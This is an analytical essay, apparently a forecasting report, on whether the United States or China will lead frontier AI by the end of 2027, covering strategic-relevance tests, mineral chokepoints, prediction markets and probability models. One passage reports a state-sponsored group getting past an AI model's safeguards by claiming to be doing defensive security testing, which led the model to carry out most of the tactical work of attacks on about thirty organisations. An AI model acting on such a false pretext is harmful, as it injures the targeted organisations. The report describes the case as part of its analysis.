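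Still, delay may be all the follower needs, because the argument assumes that the leader acts before others catch up. To act, the leader must make demands and be ready to enforce them. An American president would have to do so relying on a system that is only months old and untested in war. A Chinese leader would face the same choice against a rival better placed to recover, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power on its territory.

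The argument is therefore best supported in its first step, where AI has begun to speed up research, and weakest in its last, where a lead becomes power over a nuclear-armed rival. A compounding lead by December 2027 is possible, but turning it into such power by then would require several more steps to succeed within months.

### Four tests of irrelevance

Four tests make it easier to judge whether a country is irrelevant:

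- **Build:** Can the country train models near the frontier?
- **Obtain:** Can it get near-frontier capabilities in some other way, and keep them?
- **Inflict costs:** Can it do serious harm to the leader, or to the leader's AI industry?
- **Win over others:** Do third countries choose its technology or take its side?

A country has to fail all four tests to be strategically irrelevant. Nuclear weapons and mineral exports count under the third test, even though they aren't AI, because they limit what the leading country can do with its AI advantage. A country that passed only that test could have AI that no longer mattered and still be strategically relevant.

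### China on the four tests

China passes the **build** test. Its best models are only months behind, and it would still pass if losing rented chips delayed it by a few months.

China also passes the **obtain** test, at least for now. In July 2026 the director of the White House science office said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

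A lead in models also gives the United States limited protection if Chinese spies can use American models against it through ordinary accounts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and had it attack about thirty organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although only a few of the attacks succeeded.

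Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is the best test of how long an American monopoly lasts. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. If that is right, the monopoly lasted five months, just short of the six-month threshold for irrelevance, and covered only one field.

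The report may overstate how quickly China caught up. It comes from a company that competes with Z.ai, and the House committee that repeats it is arguing for tougher policies on Chinese AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had failed badly on a similar test in July, and Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber security. Whichever figure is right, China lacked the capability for months rather than years.

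**Inflict costs.** China's nuclear weapons would be enough to pass this test, and its hold on critical minerals gives it another way to do harm. *Artificial Intelligence* measures that hold with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A market with only one supplier scores 10,000. When one supplier dominates, the square root of the score is close to its percentage share.

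| Input | Index score | Approximate share of the largest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 100% (a Dutch company) |
| Gallium production | 9,800 | 99% (China) |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | 93% (China) |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | 90% (China) |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 90% (a Taiwanese company) |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | 79% (China) |
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | no dominant supplier |

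These minerals make up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter to the buyer. The danger is a complete cutoff, which would hurt American chip supply only after stockpiles ran out. Other countries could build refineries over several years, because China's dominance comes from its processing plants rather than geology. But they could not replace all of China's plants within thirteen months.

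Chinese open-weight models have found customers even in the leader's home market. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026, and that most of these models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run Chinese models on their own machines, so the true share could be higher or lower.

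The House investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Beyond these companies, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*.

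It is less clear that this gives China power over its users. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks it does, and compares the models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. It cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

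But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. China can withhold later versions, which gives it some leverage over customers who need to stay near the frontier, but those customers can also switch to other models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor also had a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which develops rival models, had bought it in August.

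A country that can influence others is strategically relevant even if it can't coerce them. American companies set prices with Chinese competition in mind, and governments have to defend against attackers who use Chinese models. In late September and early October, someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, according to public reports that the House committee cites. Luong also argues that widespread use of AI in Chinese factories will produce industrial data that American developers can't easily match. That advantage would build slowly, but chip controls would do little to stop it.

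China therefore passes all four tests in December 2026. It could fail the tests of building and winning customers if its next models were very late and American developers released cheap open-weight alternatives, but it would still have its nuclear weapons and refineries. The United States would pass just as easily if China took the lead.

### Europe and the holders of chokepoints

Most countries cannot train frontier models and will not be able to by the end of 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems, and that the cost of training at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a European government that could pay for a frontier training run today could pay for only a quarter to a twelfth of one with the same budget two years later.

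Europe's access to American models proved unreliable in June 2026. When the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took effect, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to Fable 5, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July, but by then France's president had warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight.

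Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signals in a crisis, so Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally for decades, each built or revived a system of their own. Training a frontier model is harder to copy than a satellite network because the frontier keeps advancing, so they recommend more modest insurance for European countries: running open-weight models on their own machines, pooling their computing power and negotiating guarantees of access. The best open-weight models are Chinese, though, so this insurance depends on Beijing continuing to publish them.

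Europe matters more under the third test. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands has ASML's lithography monopoly. If the Dutch government stopped exports, chip factories would keep their existing machines, but production would suffer gradually as repairs and expansions were delayed. Taiwan's position is stronger in the short run, because a halt to its chip production in early 2027 would deprive the United States of much of its expected growth in compute that year.

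Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands could use this leverage freely. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, and American export rules can bind foreign manufacturers, so the AI Futures Project places TSMC within America's sphere of influence. The two governments would hardly dare to cut off supply, so their leverage is worth less than the index scores suggest. But it still forces the United States to protect Taiwan and bargain with the Dutch, so neither country is irrelevant.

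| | Build | Obtain | Inflict serious costs | Win over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, months behind | Yes, mostly against the leader's wishes | Yes, with nuclear weapons and minerals | Yes, with cheap open-weight models |
| Europe | Not at the frontier | Yes, but others can withdraw it | Yes, with nuclear weapons and lithography | To a limited extent |
| Taiwan | No | Yes, but others can withdraw it | Yes, through chips and packaging | Hardly |

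### A discovery that no leaderboard would show

All of these judgements rely on capabilities that outsiders can see. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

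Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A government that alone knew a practical shortcut could read its rivals' messages, forge their digital signatures, and perhaps decrypt traffic it had recorded years earlier. This would give it a much larger strategic advantage than a few points on the Intelligence Index, without changing any public score.

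Anthropic and OpenAI say the cryptographic weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat to the public, so there may be no practical attack yet. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency nonetheless asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Both appear to be continuing it. In *AI #197*, thezvi writes that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

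A rival can still counter this particular discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods published by NIST that use different mathematics. China can adopt those methods, or its own equivalents, without knowing what the weaknesses are. Every intelligence service also now knows from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule. Large governments and banks will probably take longer.

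Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that any sufficiently strong model could find them too. If China lags by three to eight months in this kind of mathematics, a Chinese laboratory could make similar discoveries in the first half of 2027. The American advantage would then last months and would be most useful against countries that were slow to change their encryption.

The companies chose to disclose that they had found something. An intelligence agency with the same result, or a Chinese laboratory that had found it first, would have good reason to keep quiet. Public test scores can therefore show that a rival still has strong models, but they can't rule out a secret advantage for either country in one important field.

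## Forecasts on record and how much weight they deserve

Forecasts that can be checked later have to leave out secret discoveries. Most of those on record are also about related events, such as a leaderboard position at the end of 2026 or the size of a training run, rather than which country will lead on 31 December 2027. Readers must therefore first work out what each number refers to.

### What the questions ask

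Metaculus, a website that collects and combines volunteers' forecasts, asks in *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) how large the American lead will be on 1 January 2027. In October 2025 the forecast was 2.4 months on RE-Bench (a test of AI research tasks), 2.9 months on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and 3.1 months on a "top capabilities benchmark". Only 11 people had answered in the question's early days, but 101 had by October.

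These forecasts are close to the three months that Raschka measured in December 2026, but they may be hard to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar problem with a question about the best RE-Bench score of 2025. The result was Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the test's seven tasks, and two newer American models that might have done better had not been scored. No one can measure the American lead on RE-Bench unless the best Chinese model is also tested on it.

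The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* concerns training runs of at least 10^27 operations before 1 June 2027. In December 2025 the consensus forecast was 81% for a US entity and 55% for a non-US one. These total more than 100% because both can happen.

The 55% covers French and Emirati developers as well as Chinese ones. The question also needs a rule for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner. For China alone, 55% looks high. A run of that size would occupy about 320,000 H100s for three months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. That is four times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, although 8-bit arithmetic or a longer run would reduce the number of chips needed.

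In May 2026, a "yes" contract on the Polymarket prediction market *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* sold for 8 cents. The contract pays $1 if the answer is yes, so the price implied a probability of about 8%. The question covers 2026, not 2027. Under Polymarket's published rules, it resolves as "yes" if a Chinese company's model has the highest score on Arena's overall text leaderboard, without a tie, at any moment before the deadline. In late November the best Chinese model on that board was 22nd and 39 points behind, so the probability should now be well below 8%.

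Kalshi, another exchange, has a contract on which company's model will top the coding table of the LiveBench test on 31 December 2026. In August traders were offering almost 60 cents for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a 35% chance and put OpenAI slightly ahead. Nobody was bidding on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

Metaculus also asks who will develop the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet a 31% chance, OpenAI 24% and Anthropic 17%. That leaves 28% for all other developers combined, including American ones such as xAI and Meta.

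| Question | Forecast | Easily misread as |
|---|---|---|
| US lead over the rest of the world on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus) | 2.4 to 3.1 months | The lead at the end of 2027 |
| A training run of 10^27 operations before June 2027 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 81% US, 55% non-US | The chance that China keeps up |
| A Chinese model first on Arena's text board at any time up to the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | 8% | The chance of lasting Chinese leadership |
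| Top coding score on LiveBench on 31 December 2026 (Kalshi, in 商傳媒) | Almost 60% Anthropic | The chance that Anthropic has the best model overall |
| First developer of AGI, whenever that is (Metaculus) | 72% for three US companies | The chance that the US leads in 2027 |

### How wording decides the result

In October 2025 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard within a year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this a "hit" because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's WebDev board in July 2026.

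Earlier in the year, State of AI Report had set a stricter standard in *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad capability and survive routine updates. WebDev covers one kind of programming, and K3 had fallen to 22nd on Arena's front-end board by November. K3's win did not count under Polymarket's rules, which use the overall text board. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) noted alongside the grade that the lead was neither overall nor sustained, and described the frontier as a contest among three American laboratories. The "hit" is therefore poor evidence that China can take a general lead.

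An older question was even easier to satisfy. In January 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 81% chance of "yes" to *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024). It resolved "yes" five weeks after it opened, although no Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4, then eleven months old, on Epoch AI's index. A reader who saw only the title and the result would wrongly conclude that China had reached the frontier almost three years before the deadline.

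Questions about countries also need a rule for models with mixed origins. In August, a model that the American company Abacus.AI built by training Kimi K3 further ranked fifth on LiveBench's coding table with a score of 82.5. K3 itself ranked ninth with 81.5. If such a model reached first place, a rule based on the company's headquarters would credit the United States with work done largely in Beijing. On Kalshi, all nine contracts would pay nothing, because Abacus.AI has no contract there. The expert panel gave a 9.5% probability to all nine paying nothing.

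Leaderboard questions count only models that have been released or submitted for testing. RAND's question is whether a developer has *trained* a model, so a secret model would count if it were discovered. A forecaster who expects American companies to hold back their best models should therefore answer the two kinds of question differently, even with the same view of who is ahead.

The tests also change. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions to stop models from memorising the answers, so a score of 86 in August may not mean the same thing as an 86 in December. Kalshi's contract avoids part of this problem because it is based on rank instead of score and ignores any revisions after the deadline. Polymarket's rules specify what happens if the leaderboard goes offline and whether to use Arena's adjustment for writing style.

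Expert surveys can have similar faults. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. A reader of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was 99% sure of moderate progress but expected only 60% of the panel to agree should have answered 60%, which people would mistake for serious doubt. The reader wasn't certain that this was an error, but the institute agreed to correct a related fault in how it had described the results.

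### Thin markets

Prediction markets become more accurate as more people bet, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026). Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars a month, but very little of that money is bet on Chinese AI. When the Polymarket question stood at 9%, bettors had traded only $10,577 on it.

A low price in such a small market is probably too high. Suppose a trader in May thought the true chance was 2%. Buying "no" at 92 cents would have returned an expected 6.5% or so by the end of the year, or $130 on a stake of $2,000. Few people would study Chinese AI for that, so nobody had much reason to push the price down from 8%. We can infer from the price that bettors considered a Chinese win unlikely, but not whether they put the chance at 2% or 8%.

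Bettors with inside knowledge could make these markets more accurate, especially about release dates. Drew writes in *When Will We Reach AGI* that AI companies are trying to stop their employees from betting on confidential information. But in a market this small, a single large bet from an uninformed bettor can move the price.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast that China would lag by three to six months is one of the few that are both specific and partly testable. Eleven of the lag estimates listed earlier date from October 2025 or later. Seven of these are within the forecast range, two overlap its upper end and two are above it. The forecast has held up well, though the test is imperfect because most of the eleven estimates compare open models with closed ones.

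The forecast's reasoning has proved less accurate, since there is little sign that China pooled its computing power in 2026. Because the forecast was right partly for the wrong reasons, it deserves less trust after the conditions for distillation and rented chips changed in autumn 2026.

AI Futures Project also grades its own forecasts in public. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace its scenario had predicted. At that pace, developments the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would arrive around mid-2029, though METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic suggests an earlier date.

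The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now estimate zero to two months. In the comments published by the AI Futures Project, one reader asked how they could grade this without naming the leader. The complaint is fair and shows why forecasters' grades of their own work are weaker evidence than grades from somebody else.

The group has no obvious commercial interest. It worries most about AI that escapes human control and would prefer the two countries to stop racing. But it tells readers who care about the race that nothing matters more than enforcing chip sanctions, and its forecast is based on the view that compute decides the outcome.

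### Anthropic

Anthropic has a much clearer interest, because the policies it prefers would hold back companies that sell cheaper competing models. In May 2026 it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and argued that these policies could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, as in its first scenario. But some of its evidence comes from executives at Chinese laboratories who blame export controls for their shortage of chips.

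Most test results support the first half of the claim, which can be checked. The second half is conditional, and Anthropic gives no probability for it. The US government has since restricted overseas rentals, but if the lag is still under a year in 2028, Anthropic can say that policymakers didn't do enough. A forecast should therefore not treat its 12 to 24 months as a prediction.

### Tang Jie, Elon Musk and the model to beat

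In June 2026 Elon Musk wrote that China would "probably" match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long" (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Both men had commercial interests at stake, since Musk's company trains rival models and Tang's had just released GLM-5.2.

Musk and Tang disagreed less than it sounded. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, so Tang's forecast of a match by the end of December meant a lag of less than seven months, roughly the lag China already had. Musk's date meant a lag of seven to ten months.

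Tang's prediction came true on one index. By early November at the latest, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached a level on the Progress Index that no American model had reached before Fable 5.1, which implies that it passed the original Fable 5. The model came from Moonshot rather than Z.ai, but Tang's claim was about China. China still had not caught up with the American frontier, which had advanced by then.

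The result may be different on other tests, and it is different for other versions of the claim. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported that Tang had promised a Chinese model on a par with Mythos, which stands out in hacking, where Chinese models have been further behind.

Tang had been more cautious in January, when he warned a Beijing conference that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, it is at most 5% to 8% over thirteen months. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic, but he too thought catching up would take three to five years.

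These statements deserve more weight than Tang's reply to Musk, because Chinese executives gain little from telling customers and investors that their companies will probably stay behind. They may still have had a motive for saying so, such as persuading their government to let them buy more foreign chips.

The boldest prediction came from Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face. In August he said he would not be surprised if China began to dominate the frontier "later this year or next year", according to Dagens PS's *AI-vd:n*. The Swedish headline overstated this as "China wins the AI race". Delangue's company hosts open models, many of them Chinese. "Not surprised" could mean almost any probability of 20% or more, so nobody can score the forecast.

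### What research shows about experts and crowds

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that they did little better than chance on average and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. For AI, assuming that recent trends continue means assuming that China stays several months behind, which would have worked well recently.

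Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. About an hour of training made volunteers roughly 10% more accurate, and the best 2%, the original superforecasters, stayed ahead of the others from year to year. Most questions had exact criteria and ran for less than a year, so the results may not fully apply to a vaguer question about the end of 2027.

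The project also relied on averaging, which helps for a mathematical reason. If several people give probabilities pᵢ, their average is p̄, and o is the outcome (1 or 0), then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side, the Brier score of the average forecast, equals the forecasters' average Brier score minus a term for how much they disagree. Suppose three people give 10%, 20% and 60% to an event that doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.137. Their average forecast, 30%, scores 0.09, which is better than their average score but worse than the best individual score. If all three had copied the same number, averaging would not have improved the score.

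Crowds have forecast AI benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI scored 421 people, most of whom had some AI experience, on their forecasts of AI progress for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
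| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as people who expected it later.

A frontier lead is harder to forecast than a score because it is the difference between two scores. The crowd's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was off by seven percentage points, a modest error when predicting a single model's score. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was only seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the same test, so an error of that size could erase the gap or double it.

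Specialists have a mixed record too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI. A single event can't refute a 60% forecast, but if the chance was the same every year, the forecast implies only about 6% for the first year, so the panel probably expected slower progress than there has been.

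This complicates the advice to discount forecasts from people with an interest in the outcome. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts were far below what AI company heads were warning about. On this question the company heads, who benefit from high expectations, were closer to the truth than the more neutral experts. They also see their own models before anyone else does. It therefore makes sense to discount a company's claims about rivals, where it has an interest but no special knowledge, more than its claims about its own next model.

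LEAP is less useful for forecasting which country will lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists topics including AI research, company valuations and new data centres, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers AGI timelines and METR's task-length measure. These topics matter for how fast the leader could accelerate.

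### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts of their own. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that professional forecasters beat the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead of every individual bot in May. The bots are steadily improving, so the May results are weak evidence of how well December's best models forecast. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat a team of professionals in a tournament before 2030.

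An AI forecast can also repeat a human one. When the AI Futures Project published its 65% estimate, a reader posted an estimate of 70% from GPT-5.4 Pro. The model had started from the group's 65% and adjusted it for a month of news, so averaging the two would count the group's estimate almost twice.

### Weighing the forecasts

The human forecasts also often share sources. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had closed based on a 39-point Arena difference. The Next Web (2026) and Heffernan repeat that figure, and the State of AI Report cited Stanford HAI's conclusion to support its prediction about a Chinese leaderboard win, so all four publications rely on one measurement. IFP's lag of six and a half months and Epoch AI's average of seven both rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output probably come from the same analysis as CFR's. A forecaster should trace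 each number to its source and count each source only once.

Forecasters with scored records deserve more weight, but a record is informative only if its questions were hard. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 of them, or 48%, as hits by its own audit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a hit rate means little alone, because anyone can get a perfect one by predicting sunrises. A Brier score would be more useful, but it can't be calculated because the report's predictions come without probabilities. One of its nine predictions for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed model. The theft would matter greatly to the gap between the US and China if the thief were Chinese, but the prediction doesn't say how likely the theft is or who would commit it.

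On these criteria, the Metaculus forecast of a lag of about three months deserves the most weight, although it is over a year old and concerns the start of 2027. The AI Futures Project's range comes next, followed by Lin's estimate, which went against his company's interest. Delangue's remark and the State of AI "hit" deserve almost none. In the better forecasts, China probably remains some months behind, but none includes a probability that the lag will reach twelve months.

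## Working out the probabilities

A forecaster who wants the probability of a twelve-month lead therefore has to calculate it. The calculation below starts from measured lags and uses assumptions where measurements are missing. Each assumed number is labelled so that readers can change it and redo the arithmetic.

### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

Exactly one of these outcomes will be true on 31 December 2027:

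| Outcome | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|
| US leads and others are irrelevant | The US is at least one month ahead on both indices, and a panel named in advance finds that every other country has failed all four tests of relevance since 30 June 2027 |
| US leads by 12 months or more | The lag is at least 12 months on both indices, without irrelevance |
| US leads by less | The US is at least one month ahead on both indices but under 12 months ahead on at least one, without irrelevance |
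| China leads | China is at least one month ahead on both indices |
| No clear leader | Anything else, including indices that disagree about who leads, or a lead by a third country |

The two indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index and Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as they stand on 31 January 2028, which gives testers a month to score late releases. A model counts if ordinary customers in its developer's country could use it by 31 December. It belongs to the country of the company that pre-trained it, even if another company trained it further, and Google DeepMind counts as American. The lag runs from the date the leading country first released a model at least as good as the follower's best. If a publisher drops its index, the result depends on the other index alone.

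The extreme outcomes are deliberately harder to reach because both indices must agree. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fitted trend lines to two indices in July. The Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but the lines never cross on the Epoch index. If both projections came true, neither country would have a general lead.

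The irrelevance outcome does not require a twelve-month lead, because a leader whose research speeds up sharply can move far ahead in capability while the lag in months stays the same. A Chinese lead could be split by size like an American one, but the probability of each part would be too small to estimate separately. Compute share is a separate question.

### A base rate

The simplest estimate uses only how often a Chinese model has led in the past. None topped the Epoch index from the start of 2023 to the end of August 2026, the date of Epoch AI's latest published scores. It is safe to assume that none has since, given the American lead on other indices. That makes 16 quarters without a Chinese model in the lead.

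The rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance in every quarter, and that every value of that chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the record began. After n quarters without the event, the probability of at least one in the next k quarters is

k / (n + k + 1)

With n = 16 and k = 4, this gives 4/21, or about 19%. The time unit hardly matters. Counting four years instead of 16 quarters gives 17% for the next year, and counting 48 months gives 21% for the next 13 months. The starting belief matters more. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100%, lowers the answer to 10%.

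The method's main fault is that it ignores the size of the gap. It would give 19% whether the best Chinese model had trailed by a week or by five years in all those quarters. It also treats each quarter as independent, although the country that leads in one quarter usually starts the next one ahead.

### The lag as a random walk

A random walk uses the size of the gap. It treats the lag as a number that moves up or down by unpredictable amounts, with no tendency in either direction. If the lag is now L months, the probability that it reaches zero at some point in the next T years is

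2Φ(−L / (σ√T))

Here σ is the typical change in one year, measured in months. Over T years the typical change is σ√T rather than σT, because some of the ups and downs cancel out. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The forecast period is 390 days, so T is 1.07.

Estimating σ requires a series of lags measured in the same way. The table calculates one from Epoch AI's scores.

| End of | Best Chinese model | First American model as good | Lag (months) | Gap to best American model (points) |
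|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | o1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Sept 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | o3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.6 | 8.9 |
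| Aug 2026 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Squaring each change in the lag, adding the squares, dividing by the 1.92 years covered and taking the square root gives a σ of 3.3 months. The forecast assumes 3.5 months, rounded up because eight changes are a small sample.

Three starting lags cover most of the evidence: four, seven and nine months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is up to seven months behind in cyber security. *How far behind are open models?* found a range of lags centred on nine months on private tests. The table shows, for each lag, the probability that China draws level at any time before the end of 2027.

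| σ (months) | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| 6.6 | 56% | 31% | 19% |
| 9 | 67% | 45% | 33% |

The second row uses a different index, the Intelligence Index, on which yaroslavvb tracks the lag of open models. That lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for V4 Pro in April 2026. A change of that size would be typical of a random walk with a σ of about 6.6. But those are the widest and narrowest gaps in the recent record, so comparing them exaggerates the movement.

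### Sudden jumps

In the third row, the Epoch series begins one quarter earlier. The lag fell from 15.6 months at the end of June 2024 to 3.4 months three months later, and including that single drop raises σ from 3.3 to about 9.

The drop was so large because the American frontier had been almost flat. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out 14 months apart but differ by only 2.6 points on the index. The best Chinese score rose by 3.7 points that summer, enough to pass every American model released in that period. The frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year, so the same gain would now cut the lag by roughly three months. A plateau can sharply reduce a follower's lag, but the follower still needs a better model than the leader's best to take the lead.

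This is a good reason to prefer 3.5 to 9, but it does not rule out another jump. American companies could stall while Chinese ones continue, or someone could steal the best American model's weights. A random walk with steady steps misses events like these, so the forecast has to allow for them separately.

The lag regularly rises between Chinese releases and drops at each one. This also makes the estimate of σ too large, because the rises and drops add to the measured changes but cancel out over time.

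As another check, the same formula can be applied to the gap in points, using the last column of the Epoch table. The gap has a σ of 5.3 points and averages 7.2 points over the nine dates. China has a 19% chance of drawing level by the end of 2027 if the gap starts at that average, and a 35% chance if it starts at August's 5.2 points.

Both figures are probably too high. A random walk with steps of that size would on average have ranged over about nine points in those two years, but the gap ranged over fewer than five. The gap seems to return towards the middle, perhaps because followers can copy old advances more easily than they can make new ones. If so, a Chinese lead and a very long American one are both less likely than a random walk implies.

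Raschka's newer estimate of a three-month lag, the most recent available, would give a 41% chance of drawing level if σ is 3.5. That probability is also too high if the frontier is moving faster than before, because each month of lag then represents more capability. thezvi made this point in July in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the lag was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

### Reaching first place and keeping it

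The formula gives the probability that China draws level at any time, while the question is about who leads on the last day of 2027. A random walk that has just reached zero is equally likely to end above or below it. Half the paths that reach zero therefore end with China ahead, which explains the 2 in the formula. Halving the 27%, 5% and 1% probabilities of drawing level gives about 13%, 3% and under 1% for China being ahead on that day.

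Individual models lose first place quickly. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year, but the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. From September 2024 to June 2026, twelve successive models held first place for an average of 53 days each. A Chinese model that took the lead in April 2027 would probably lose it by December, though perhaps to another Chinese model.

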